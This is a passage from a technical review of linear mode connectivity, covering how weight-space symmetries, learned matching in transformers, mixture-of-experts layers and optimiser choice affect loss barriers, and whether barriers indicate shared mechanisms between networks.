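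The paper reports a 6.8-point barrier in accuracy with swapped names along this line. That barrier is measured from the plain mean of two very unequal endpoints down to the lowest point on the line, so a low value near the first seed can look like a barrier. Halfway along, accuracy was 70.9 per cent, well above the endpoints' mean of 57.5 per cent.

This is a small study of one base model, using synthetic data that other language models labelled. It measures accuracy, whereas the claims about connectivity concern loss. It gives a plausible counterexample to the rule that a flat line implies a shared mechanism, but we can't use it to estimate how often the rule fails.

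### Unbounded barriers between networks that compute the same function

A barrier that remains after neuron matching doesn't necessarily mean that two networks use different mechanisms, because the search may not have included the right symmetry. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* how large such a barrier can be.

Their construction uses rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number g and dividing its outgoing weights by g leaves the network's output unchanged. The simplest case is a network with one neuron per layer that computes w₂w₁x, with x = 1 and a target of 1. Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Take the two networks (g, 1/g) and (1/g, g), where g is at least 1. Both compute x. At the midpoint, both weights equal (g + 1/g)/2, so the loss is

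[((g + 1/g)/2)² − 1]² = (g − 1/g)⁴/16.

| g | First network | Second network | Loss at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | 0.32 |
| 5 | (5, 0.2) | (0.2, 5) | 33 |
| 10 | (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | 600 |

We can make the barrier as large as we like by increasing g, even though the two networks give the same output on every input. Changing g gradually from one network to the other gives a curved path of zero loss. The layer has only one neuron, so reordering can't lower the barrier.

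Zhao and colleagues prove the general result for networks of any depth with ReLU or a similar function before the last layer. They also show that, under a mild extra condition, barriers can still be arbitrarily large after the neurons of the rescaled layer are reordered. Their proof doesn't cover reordering other layers as well.

If the weights have a maximum size, so does the barrier from this kind of rescaling, but that maximum can be high. In the table, a maximum weight of 10 still allows a barrier of 600.

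Some symmetries produce barriers without large weights. In a linear network, changing the sign of both weights turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) without affecting the output, but the midpoint is (0, 0), with a loss of 1. Two successive linear layers allow many more changes of this kind, because the second layer can undo any invertible matrix applied after the first. Zhao and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices in attention multiply each other directly and so allow the same changes. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* describes linear connectivity as typically absent between raw weights but often present after researchers account for neuron order and these rotations. A search over neuron orders alone would miss a connection that requires a rotation.

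Another result of Zhao and colleagues relates the height of the loss on the line to the shape of the low-loss region. Suppose a curve of constant loss joins two networks at distance d from each other, and its curvature is nowhere greater than κ. If κd is small, every point on the straight line lies within about

κd²/8

of the region with that loss. If the loss also changes by at most C per unit of distance, it rises by at most Cκd²/8 along the line. Doubling the distance between the networks makes this limit four times as large. Neither d nor κ depends directly on which features the networks use, so two networks with the same mechanism can have a barrier simply because they are far apart on a strongly curved part of the region.

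### The defence that the claim holds up to symmetry

Lubana and colleagues anticipated the objection about rescaling. Their Conjecture 1 applies only to networks that remain disconnected "up to architectural symmetries", which would exclude pairs like (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). But in an appendix they restate the conjecture, allowing only for differences in neuron order. The rescaled pairs contradict that version unless it covers only networks that training produces.

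Gradient descent reaches only a tiny fraction of the solutions that rescaling can create, and weight decay tends to balance the sizes of the weights in successive layers. Random starting weights, by contrast, make all neuron orders equally likely.

This defence works well for the one-neuron network. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w₁² − w₂² at its starting value. If both weights start out small, they therefore end up almost equal in size, far from (10, 0.1). Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that training may reach only a small part of the low-loss region, which would explain why experiments find flat lines despite their theorem. But this argument does not apply to every symmetry. For example, weight decay penalizes (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally.

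This defence makes the conjecture hard to refute. A critic would have to find two trained networks with the same mechanism and show that no symmetry connects them. An exhaustive search is infeasible even for neuron order alone, and Zhao and colleagues describe finding the complete set of symmetries as an open problem for many architectures. When a barrier remains, a defender can always suggest another symmetry or a better search.

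Researchers could also define "symmetry" too broadly. If it included any change of weights that preserves a network's function, a symmetry would relate every pair of networks that compute the same function. For those pairs, the conjecture would be true by definition and a barrier would provide no information. To make the conjecture testable, researchers would need to state before the experiment which symmetries they allow and how they will search for them.

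They would also need to know how often the search fails on networks with the same mechanism. By Bayes' rule, finding a barrier multiplies the odds that two networks have different mechanisms by

P(barrier | different mechanisms) / P(barrier | same mechanism).

Suppose that a permutation search leaves a barrier between 90 per cent of pairs with different mechanisms. If it also leaves one between 80 per cent of pairs with the same mechanism, finding a barrier multiplies the odds that a pair's mechanisms differ by only 1.1. If it leaves one between only 10 per cent of same-mechanism pairs, the factor is 9. Ordinary ResNet-18 networks still had a large barrier after matching, before REPAIR, which suggests that the factor can be close to 1 for standard networks. However, nobody had checked that those pairs shared a mechanism.

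A flat line is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if flat lines rarely occur between networks with different mechanisms. Such lines may not be rare when the networks are very wide, because the average of two very wide networks can work by running both side by side.

### Combining barriers, counterfactual data and internal comparisons

The weaknesses of each measure suggest using three together on the same networks:

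1. Measure the barrier on ordinary data, using symmetries and a search method chosen in advance. Include pairs with deliberately different mechanisms, and pairs that differ only by a known symmetry, to see how often the search gives a misleading result.
2. Measure each endpoint's loss on counterfactual data. Change attributes one at a time and in combination, because a network that takes a majority vote of several cues can hide its reliance on any one of them.
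3. Compare the internal computations, for example by replacing the activations of chosen components and checking whether the same kinds of component carry the same information in both networks.

The results would support different conclusions in different combinations.

| Line | Losses on counterfactual data | Internal computation | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Similar | Similar | A shared solution, as far as the tests go |
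| Flat | Different | Either | One basin with different mechanisms |
| Flat | Similar | Different | The same reliance on features, computed differently |
| Barrier | Different | Either | What Conjecture 1 predicts |
| Barrier | Similar | Similar | A missed symmetry, or a barrier unrelated to mechanism |
| Barrier | Similar | Different | The same reliance on features, computed differently |

The internal comparison is necessary because two networks can behave identically while computing their outputs in different ways. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a clear case in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. A network with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain have exactly the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about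 17 trials.

He and colleagues also compared circuits, the small sets of components that carry the information a task needs. They ran a model on one input and replaced the activations of some components with those from a second input. If the model's answer changed to suit the second input, those components carried the relevant information. They defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of components that changed the answer this way more often than a chosen threshold.

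Thirty small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, all identified with 100 per cent accuracy whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

They then tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their seed. The task was to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. All six models scored between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accuracy. At the 90 per cent threshold, each of the five seed models needed two attention heads (components that move information between words). At 95 per cent, some needed two and others three.

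Part of this difference may come from the threshold. If two heads succeed 94.9 per cent of the time in one model and 95.1 per cent in another, the circuit sizes differ at the 95 per cent threshold even though the models are almost identical. In one language model, the size went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Circuit size is also a coarse measure, since two heads could do different work in different models. He and colleagues show that the number of trials needed to establish a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the circuit's distance from the threshold, so halving that distance takes about four times as many trials.

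Tools for comparing networks' internal computations can give results that depend on the tool's own random seed. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are separate networks that researchers train to break activations into interpretable features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across seeds among their failure modes. A difference between two networks' feature lists may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. To tell which, researchers would need to train several autoencoders on each network.

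Researchers still rarely compare circuits between seeds. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how training shapes networks, notes that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single moment in training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it would appear with another seed. The paper cites Rivière and Trott, who found that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of a word are in different layers in different seeds.

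There appears to be no published study that measures loss barriers and analyses circuits in the same networks. The closest evidence comes from the 100 BERT fine-tunes. Separate studies have measured the barriers between them, tested them on HANS and stitched their layers together. But Brown and colleagues did not choose the models they stitched by basin, and stitching shows whether two layers are compatible without identifying the circuit involved. A study could fill this gap by tracing how several models from each basin handle word overlap.

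## Whether the results carry over to large transformers

Most experiments on neuron matching use small image classifiers, but the safety question concerns large language models, which are transformers. Reordering neurons is not enough to line up two transformers, because their design allows other changes that preserve the function. When researchers search over these changes too, they find that the loss stays flat along the line between some small transformers, and that the barriers between large ones are much lower. But the most successful searches use data to lower the loss on the line, so their results need more careful interpretation than matches based on weights alone.

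### Symmetries other than neuron order

For each word or image patch, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes an update and adds it to the list. Attention layers move information between words, and feed-forward layers process each word separately. A normalisation step rescales the list just before a layer reads it. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the list by the root mean square of its entries.

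ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so an ordinary layer allows reordering but not rotation. RMSNorm divides by a number that depends only on the length of the whole list, so the residual stream can be rotated freely. Suppose a layer reads the stream x with weights W_in, applies some function h and writes the result back with weights W_out:

x_next = x + h(RMSNorm(x) W_in) W_out.

Let G be a rotation matrix, so that GGᵀ = I. Replace W_in with GᵀW_in and W_out with W_out G, and give the layer the rotated stream xG. A rotation doesn't change the length of a list, so RMSNorm(xG) = RMSNorm(x)G, and the new layer computes

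xG + h(RMSNorm(x) GGᵀ W_in) W_out G = x_next G.

As with permutations, the predictions do not change if every layer uses the same rotation G and the last step of the network undoes it. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean as well as rescaling, but moving that subtraction into the neighbouring weights gives them the same symmetry.

A rotation can create a barrier just as a swap of two neurons can. Suppose one network writes two numbers into the residual stream, normalises them and reads them out, and another does the same with the stream rotated by an angle θ. If we average their weights, the output is cos(θ/2) times the correct one, which is 71 per cent for a rotation of 90 degrees and close to zero for a rotation near 180 degrees. Reordering the two numbers cannot undo a rotation of, say, 45 degrees.

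The other symmetries are inside the layers:

- An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference.
- Each head scores pairs of words with the product XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ, where X holds the streams of all the words and W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel.
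- Each head also multiplies its value weights W_V by its output weights W_O. Replacing them with W_V M and M⁻¹W_O leaves that product unchanged too.
- The hidden units of a feed-forward layer can be in any order, as in an ordinary network. Some newer designs multiply two sets of units together, which also allows certain rescalings.

Some designs restrict this freedom. Rotary position encoding, for example, acts between the queries and the keys, so only some choices of M still cancel.

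### Learned matching on small transformers

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, extended weight matching to rotations and attention heads. The rotation that brings two sets of weights closest together has an exact solution. To pair the heads, they compared the query-key and value-output products, which do not depend on the choice of M. They then refined the result with a method called learned matching:

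1. Start from the reorderings and rotation that weight matching gives.
2. Apply them to network B, which leaves its function unchanged.
3. Average A and B at a random point between 40 and 60 per cent of the way along the line.
4. Compute the loss of the averaged network on a batch of training data.
5. Adjust the reorderings and rotation to lower that loss, without training the weights of A or B, and repeat.

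They tested small vision transformers, which classify images, and GPT-2-style language models. Both kinds had six layers. The vision transformers had a residual stream of 256 numbers, and the group trained them with four seeds. The language models had a stream of 512 numbers, and the group trained two of them on books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data. In the fourth row, learned matching could reorder the residual stream but not rotate it.

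| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotation was therefore necessary to remove the barrier between the vision transformers. A barrier remained between the language models. Language models are often measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (lower is better), so a barrier of 0.41 means that perplexity is about 50 per cent higher than it would be without the barrier.

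Weight matching uses no data, yet it removed about four-fifths of the barrier on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence that the trained networks share some structure. Starting from weight matching, learned matching removed the rest within one or two passes through the training data. When Theus and colleagues skipped weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes. Learned matching therefore does not remove the barrier from every starting point, although a better search might have succeeded without weight matching.

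The method also works on networks of different widths, because a rectangular matrix can map a narrow residual stream into a wider one without changing the lengths of its vectors. On the path between the two networks, loss rose noticeably near the narrower one, but a stretch closer to the wider one had zero loss.

### Matching both networks at once

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied learned matching to much larger models. Their version, dual learned matching, adjusts both networks instead of keeping one fixed. It also trains the invertible matrices inside the attention heads and samples points from the whole line. The heads and feed-forward units stay in the order set by weight matching, since training did not change any pairing.

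Adjusting both networks makes the same lines available as adjusting only one. Rotating A by G_A and B by G_B is equivalent to rotating only B by G_B G_Aᵀ, then applying G_A to the averaged network, and this last step does not change the network's function. Li and Shen prove this and conclude that the dual method only makes the search easier. It still lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for a language model with 160 million weights, and from 1.05 to 0.82 for a medium-sized vision transformer. Some of the barrier left by the one-sided method therefore came from an incomplete search, not from a difference between the networks.

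They used published models, so the networks in each pair did not differ only in their seed:

- For the small and medium vision transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, one network was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, and then on ImageNet, while the other was trained on ImageNet alone. The large pair, ViT-L, combines a network of the first kind with one from another software library, whose training the paper does not describe.
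- For Pythia, one network was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Each saw about 300 billion tokens.
- For HF-1.8B, one network was trained on educational web pages and the other on the Pile, each for 350 billion tokens.
- The last pair consists of OLMo-7B and a model called OLMo-7B-Twin-2T.

The next table gives the loss barriers, the vision transformers' ImageNet accuracy, and the language models' perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

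| Model | No matching | Weight matching | Dual learned matching | Endpoints | Worst point after dual matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 6.58 | 6.58 | 1.11 | 81.4%, 78.7% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B | 6.57 | 6.50 | 0.82 | 84.6%, 79.1% | 63.8% |
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 | 85.8%, 83.0% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 | 138.6, 165.9 | 353.3 |
| Pythia-70M | 5.90 | – | 0.06 | 63.1, 66.3 | 68.9 |
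| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 | 71.3, 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 | 22.3, 24.5 | 33.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 | 17.7, 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 5.91 | – | 0.19 | 15.9, 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 | 13.2, 13.0 | 15.7 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | – | 0.55 | 15.7, 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 | 10.8, 11.6 | 51.8 |

These reductions are large, but the paper's summary of them is generous. It describes the barrier at 160 million weights as near zero, although a barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20 per cent. ViT-L stays above 69 per cent accuracy along the whole line, as the paper claims. However, its worst point is 15 percentage points below the average of the endpoints, whereas Frankle and colleagues allowed a drop of 2 points.

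The claim that billion-parameter models have small barriers holds for Pythia but not for OLMo-7B, whose perplexity rises almost fivefold. Size cannot explain the difference, since Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B both have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of optimisation may matter.

We also can't tell how much of any remaining barrier comes from the seed, because the two Pythia models at each size were trained on different data, as were the two HF-1.8B models. The paper doesn't state whether the networks in a pair started from the same weights. If they did, the comparison would be closer to a branching experiment with a split at step zero than to a test of independent runs.

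### What a match trained on the loss can show

Training the match on the loss is a legitimate way to show that two networks can be connected. Entezari and colleagues conjectured only that a suitable reordering exists, so any method of finding one is acceptable, and the same reasoning applies to rotations. The transformations leave both endpoints' functions unchanged, and both papers measured language-model barriers on test text held out from the matching. A low barrier therefore shows that well-matched equivalents of the two networks exist and that a search with data can find them.

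Connecting networks through trained transformations is weaker evidence that they reached the same solution, because the transformations may be flexible enough to connect networks that differ. For Pythia-160M, the rotation and the value-output matrices alone contain about 880,000 adjustable numbers, roughly half a per cent of the model's weights. Li and Shen trained the transformations for this model on about 400 million tokens of WikiText.

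The matching also seems to have adapted the averaged networks to WikiText. Pythia-6.9B has a perplexity of 13.2 at one endpoint and 13.0 at the other, but 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line from the first endpoint and 9.8 near the second. At the midpoint it is 15.7. Without matching, the perplexity a tenth of the way along was 16.2, so the matching produced the improvement. The most likely reason is that Pythia was originally trained on the Pile, whereas the matching favored any change that improved performance on WikiText.

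These dips also make the line look flatter than it is. The barrier formula compares the midpoint with the endpoints and gives 0.18, but the rise from the dips to the midpoint is about 0.48. The convexity gap that Juneja and colleagues used for BERT would therefore be at least 0.48 for this pair and at least 0.58 for Pythia-160M.

The weight matching results are another reason for caution. Weight matching removed most of the barrier between the small vision transformers that Theus and colleagues trained, but almost none between the larger published models, and it raised the barrier for Pythia-410M. Nearly all of the improvement for the larger models came from training on data. This may be partly because the models in each pair were trained on different data, but these results still don't provide the data-free evidence of common structure that the small networks did.

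Low loss on WikiText also did not preserve the models' other abilities. The table gives accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions for Pythia-1B.

| Model | PIQA (physical common sense) | SciQ (science) | ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Average without matching | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Average after dual matching | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

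Guessing would score 50 per cent on PIQA and about 25 per cent on the other two. The matched average kept much of the original model's ability on SciQ, but it was barely better than the unmatched average on PIQA. Li and Shen attribute the drop in scores to the limited data used for matching and expect more data to help. They do not report the barrier on the Pile, so it is unclear whether the loss stays flat along the line even for the kind of text the models were trained on.

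They conclude that large models are not isolated endpoints but "symmetry-related representations". If this meant a symmetry turned one model into the other, a perfect match would give the two models identical weights, and averaging them would not reduce performance on any test. Their results support the weaker claim that the models have enough in common for a trained match to preserve much of their performance on WikiText.

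To strengthen the case, researchers would need to test pairs of networks that ought to fail. Both papers compare several matching methods on the same pairs and remove some of the transformations in turn, but neither matches networks known to differ. One control would match a trained network to one with random weights. The barrier would be misleading there, because it is measured relative to the average of the two networks' losses, and the random network's high loss raises that average. Researchers could instead compare the loss of the averaged network with that of the trained one, which would show how much the search can achieve without a second trained solution.

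The BERT fine-tunes would be a more relevant control, because models in the two clusters handle word overlap differently. If learned matching removed the barrier between the clusters, a flat line found this way could connect models that use different rules. If matching found flat lines within clusters but not between them, the lines found between large models would be better evidence of a shared solution.

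### Mixture-of-experts layers

Some large language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several feed-forward networks called experts. A gate scores the experts for each word, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines the experts' outputs in those proportions. In sparse versions, only the experts with the highest scores contribute.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gate is unchanged if we reorder the experts together with their scores, or add the same constant to every score, since the shares depend only on the differences between scores. It proves that the gate has no other symmetries under conditions that exclude coincidences such as two identical experts. The proof does not cover sparse layers that use a single expert at a time, where the scores can also be rescaled. Adding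 a constant never affects the barrier, so only the order of the experts matters for matching.

Their algorithm first pairs the experts by comparing either their gates or their internal weights, then matches the neurons within each pair. It needs no data, so the concern about fitting the line does not apply. In small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, it reduced the barrier to about a tenth of its original size. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and the algorithm's choice ranked between second and fifth best on average. With a poor order, the barrier could be nearly as high as without matching.

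However, these transformers were not trained independently. Tran and colleagues took a pretrained transformer, replaced one or more feed-forward layers with new mixture-of-experts layers, and trained only those, so the two networks in a pair shared all their other weights. They also reset a single ordinary feed-forward layer and fine-tuned the network with different seeds. Even without matching, the barrier was at most 0.05 on five text datasets. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that such low barriers may only show that the networks stayed in the same basin.

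The paper is also inconsistent about the starting weights of the new layers, which the main text describes as independent and an appendix describes as identical. The large benefit from matching suggests that they were independent, because Kwok and colleagues found that weight matching did not help networks with the same starting weights. Either way, the experiments show that expert order can hide a connection, but they don't show that two separately pretrained mixture-of-experts models would connect.

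### Networks trained with different optimisers

Laboratories may also use different optimisers, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* examines whether this changes where training ends. It compares AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the singular values of each weight update nearly equal. The comparison uses small language models, with 30 to 50 million weights.

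The group used the learned matching of Theus and colleagues to measure barriers on five text datasets for pairs trained with the same optimiser. Averaged over five seeds, the barriers on the straight line ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 with AdamW and from 0.18 to 0.43 with Muon. The earlier figure of 0.41 falls within both ranges, which shows that it was not peculiar to one pair or dataset.

The group then added a trained bend to the path, which lowered every barrier to 0.06 or less. Similar paths joined AdamW models to Muon models. Along one of them, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, while the singular values of the weights gradually changed from AdamW's uneven pattern to Muon's more even one. Since a low-loss curve can join networks with different mechanisms, these paths do not show that the two optimisers reach the same solution.

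The proof in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* that different optimisers can end in separate pieces of the zero-loss set uses a network with only two neurons, and it holds even after reordering. A small case of its construction shows how it works. The training data are the four points ±(0.8, 0.2) and ±(−0.8, 1.8), and the target is 1 for each. Two networks fit them exactly:

- The first has neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and computes |x₁ + x₂|.
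- The second has neurons with incoming weights (1.25, 0) and (−1.25, 0), and computes |1.25x₁|.

If AdamW converges, weight decay limits the size of its largest weight. For Muon, the limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The first network has a smaller maximum weight than the second (1 compared with 1.25) but a larger singular value, because its weight vectors are longer (1.41 compared with 1.25). With suitable weight decay, AdamW can therefore fit the data only with solutions of the first kind, and Muon only with solutions of the second.

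As in the earlier two-neuron example, even a curved path between the two kinds must cross a barrier, because one neuron's weighted sum has to pass through zero for some pair of opposite training points. When it does, the loss (half the squared error) is at least 1/2.

The two networks also behave differently on new inputs such as (0, 1), where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. In this example, the choice of optimiser determines which region of zero loss the network reaches and which rule it learns, although both rules fit the training data equally well.

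The example depends on using only two neurons and on the choice of data and weight decay. In sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the zero-loss solutions form one connected set, but the solutions that each optimiser allows may still occupy separate parts of it, depending on the weight decay. The proof refutes any general claim that the endpoint is independent of the optimiser apart from neuron order, but it does not show that AdamW and Muon lead large language models to learn different rules.

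### Mechanism and unfamiliar inputs

None of these four papers tests whether connected transformers use the same mechanism, either by changing one attribute of the input at a time or by comparing the circuits behind the models' answers. They also do not measure how often the two endpoints give the same answer to unfamiliar questions.

Two experiments used data that played no part in building the path, but both concern the networks between the endpoints. The multiple-choice scores measure how much ability two Pythia models lose when averaged. The optimiser study evaluated paths between AdamW and Muon models on text from other datasets, and found some intermediate models with a lower loss than the weighted average of the endpoint losses. Those models may be useful, but their lower loss doesn't show that the endpoints respond to unfamiliar text in the same way.

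The published models already allow a first test of whether the barrier predicts how similarly two models behave. The Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B pairs are similar in size but have very different barriers after matching. Researchers could measure how often the two models in each pair disagree on unfamiliar questions, and whether they depend on the same cues. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, but if the OLMo models agreed with each other as much as the Pythia models did, there would be reason to doubt that the barrier predicts behaviour at this scale.
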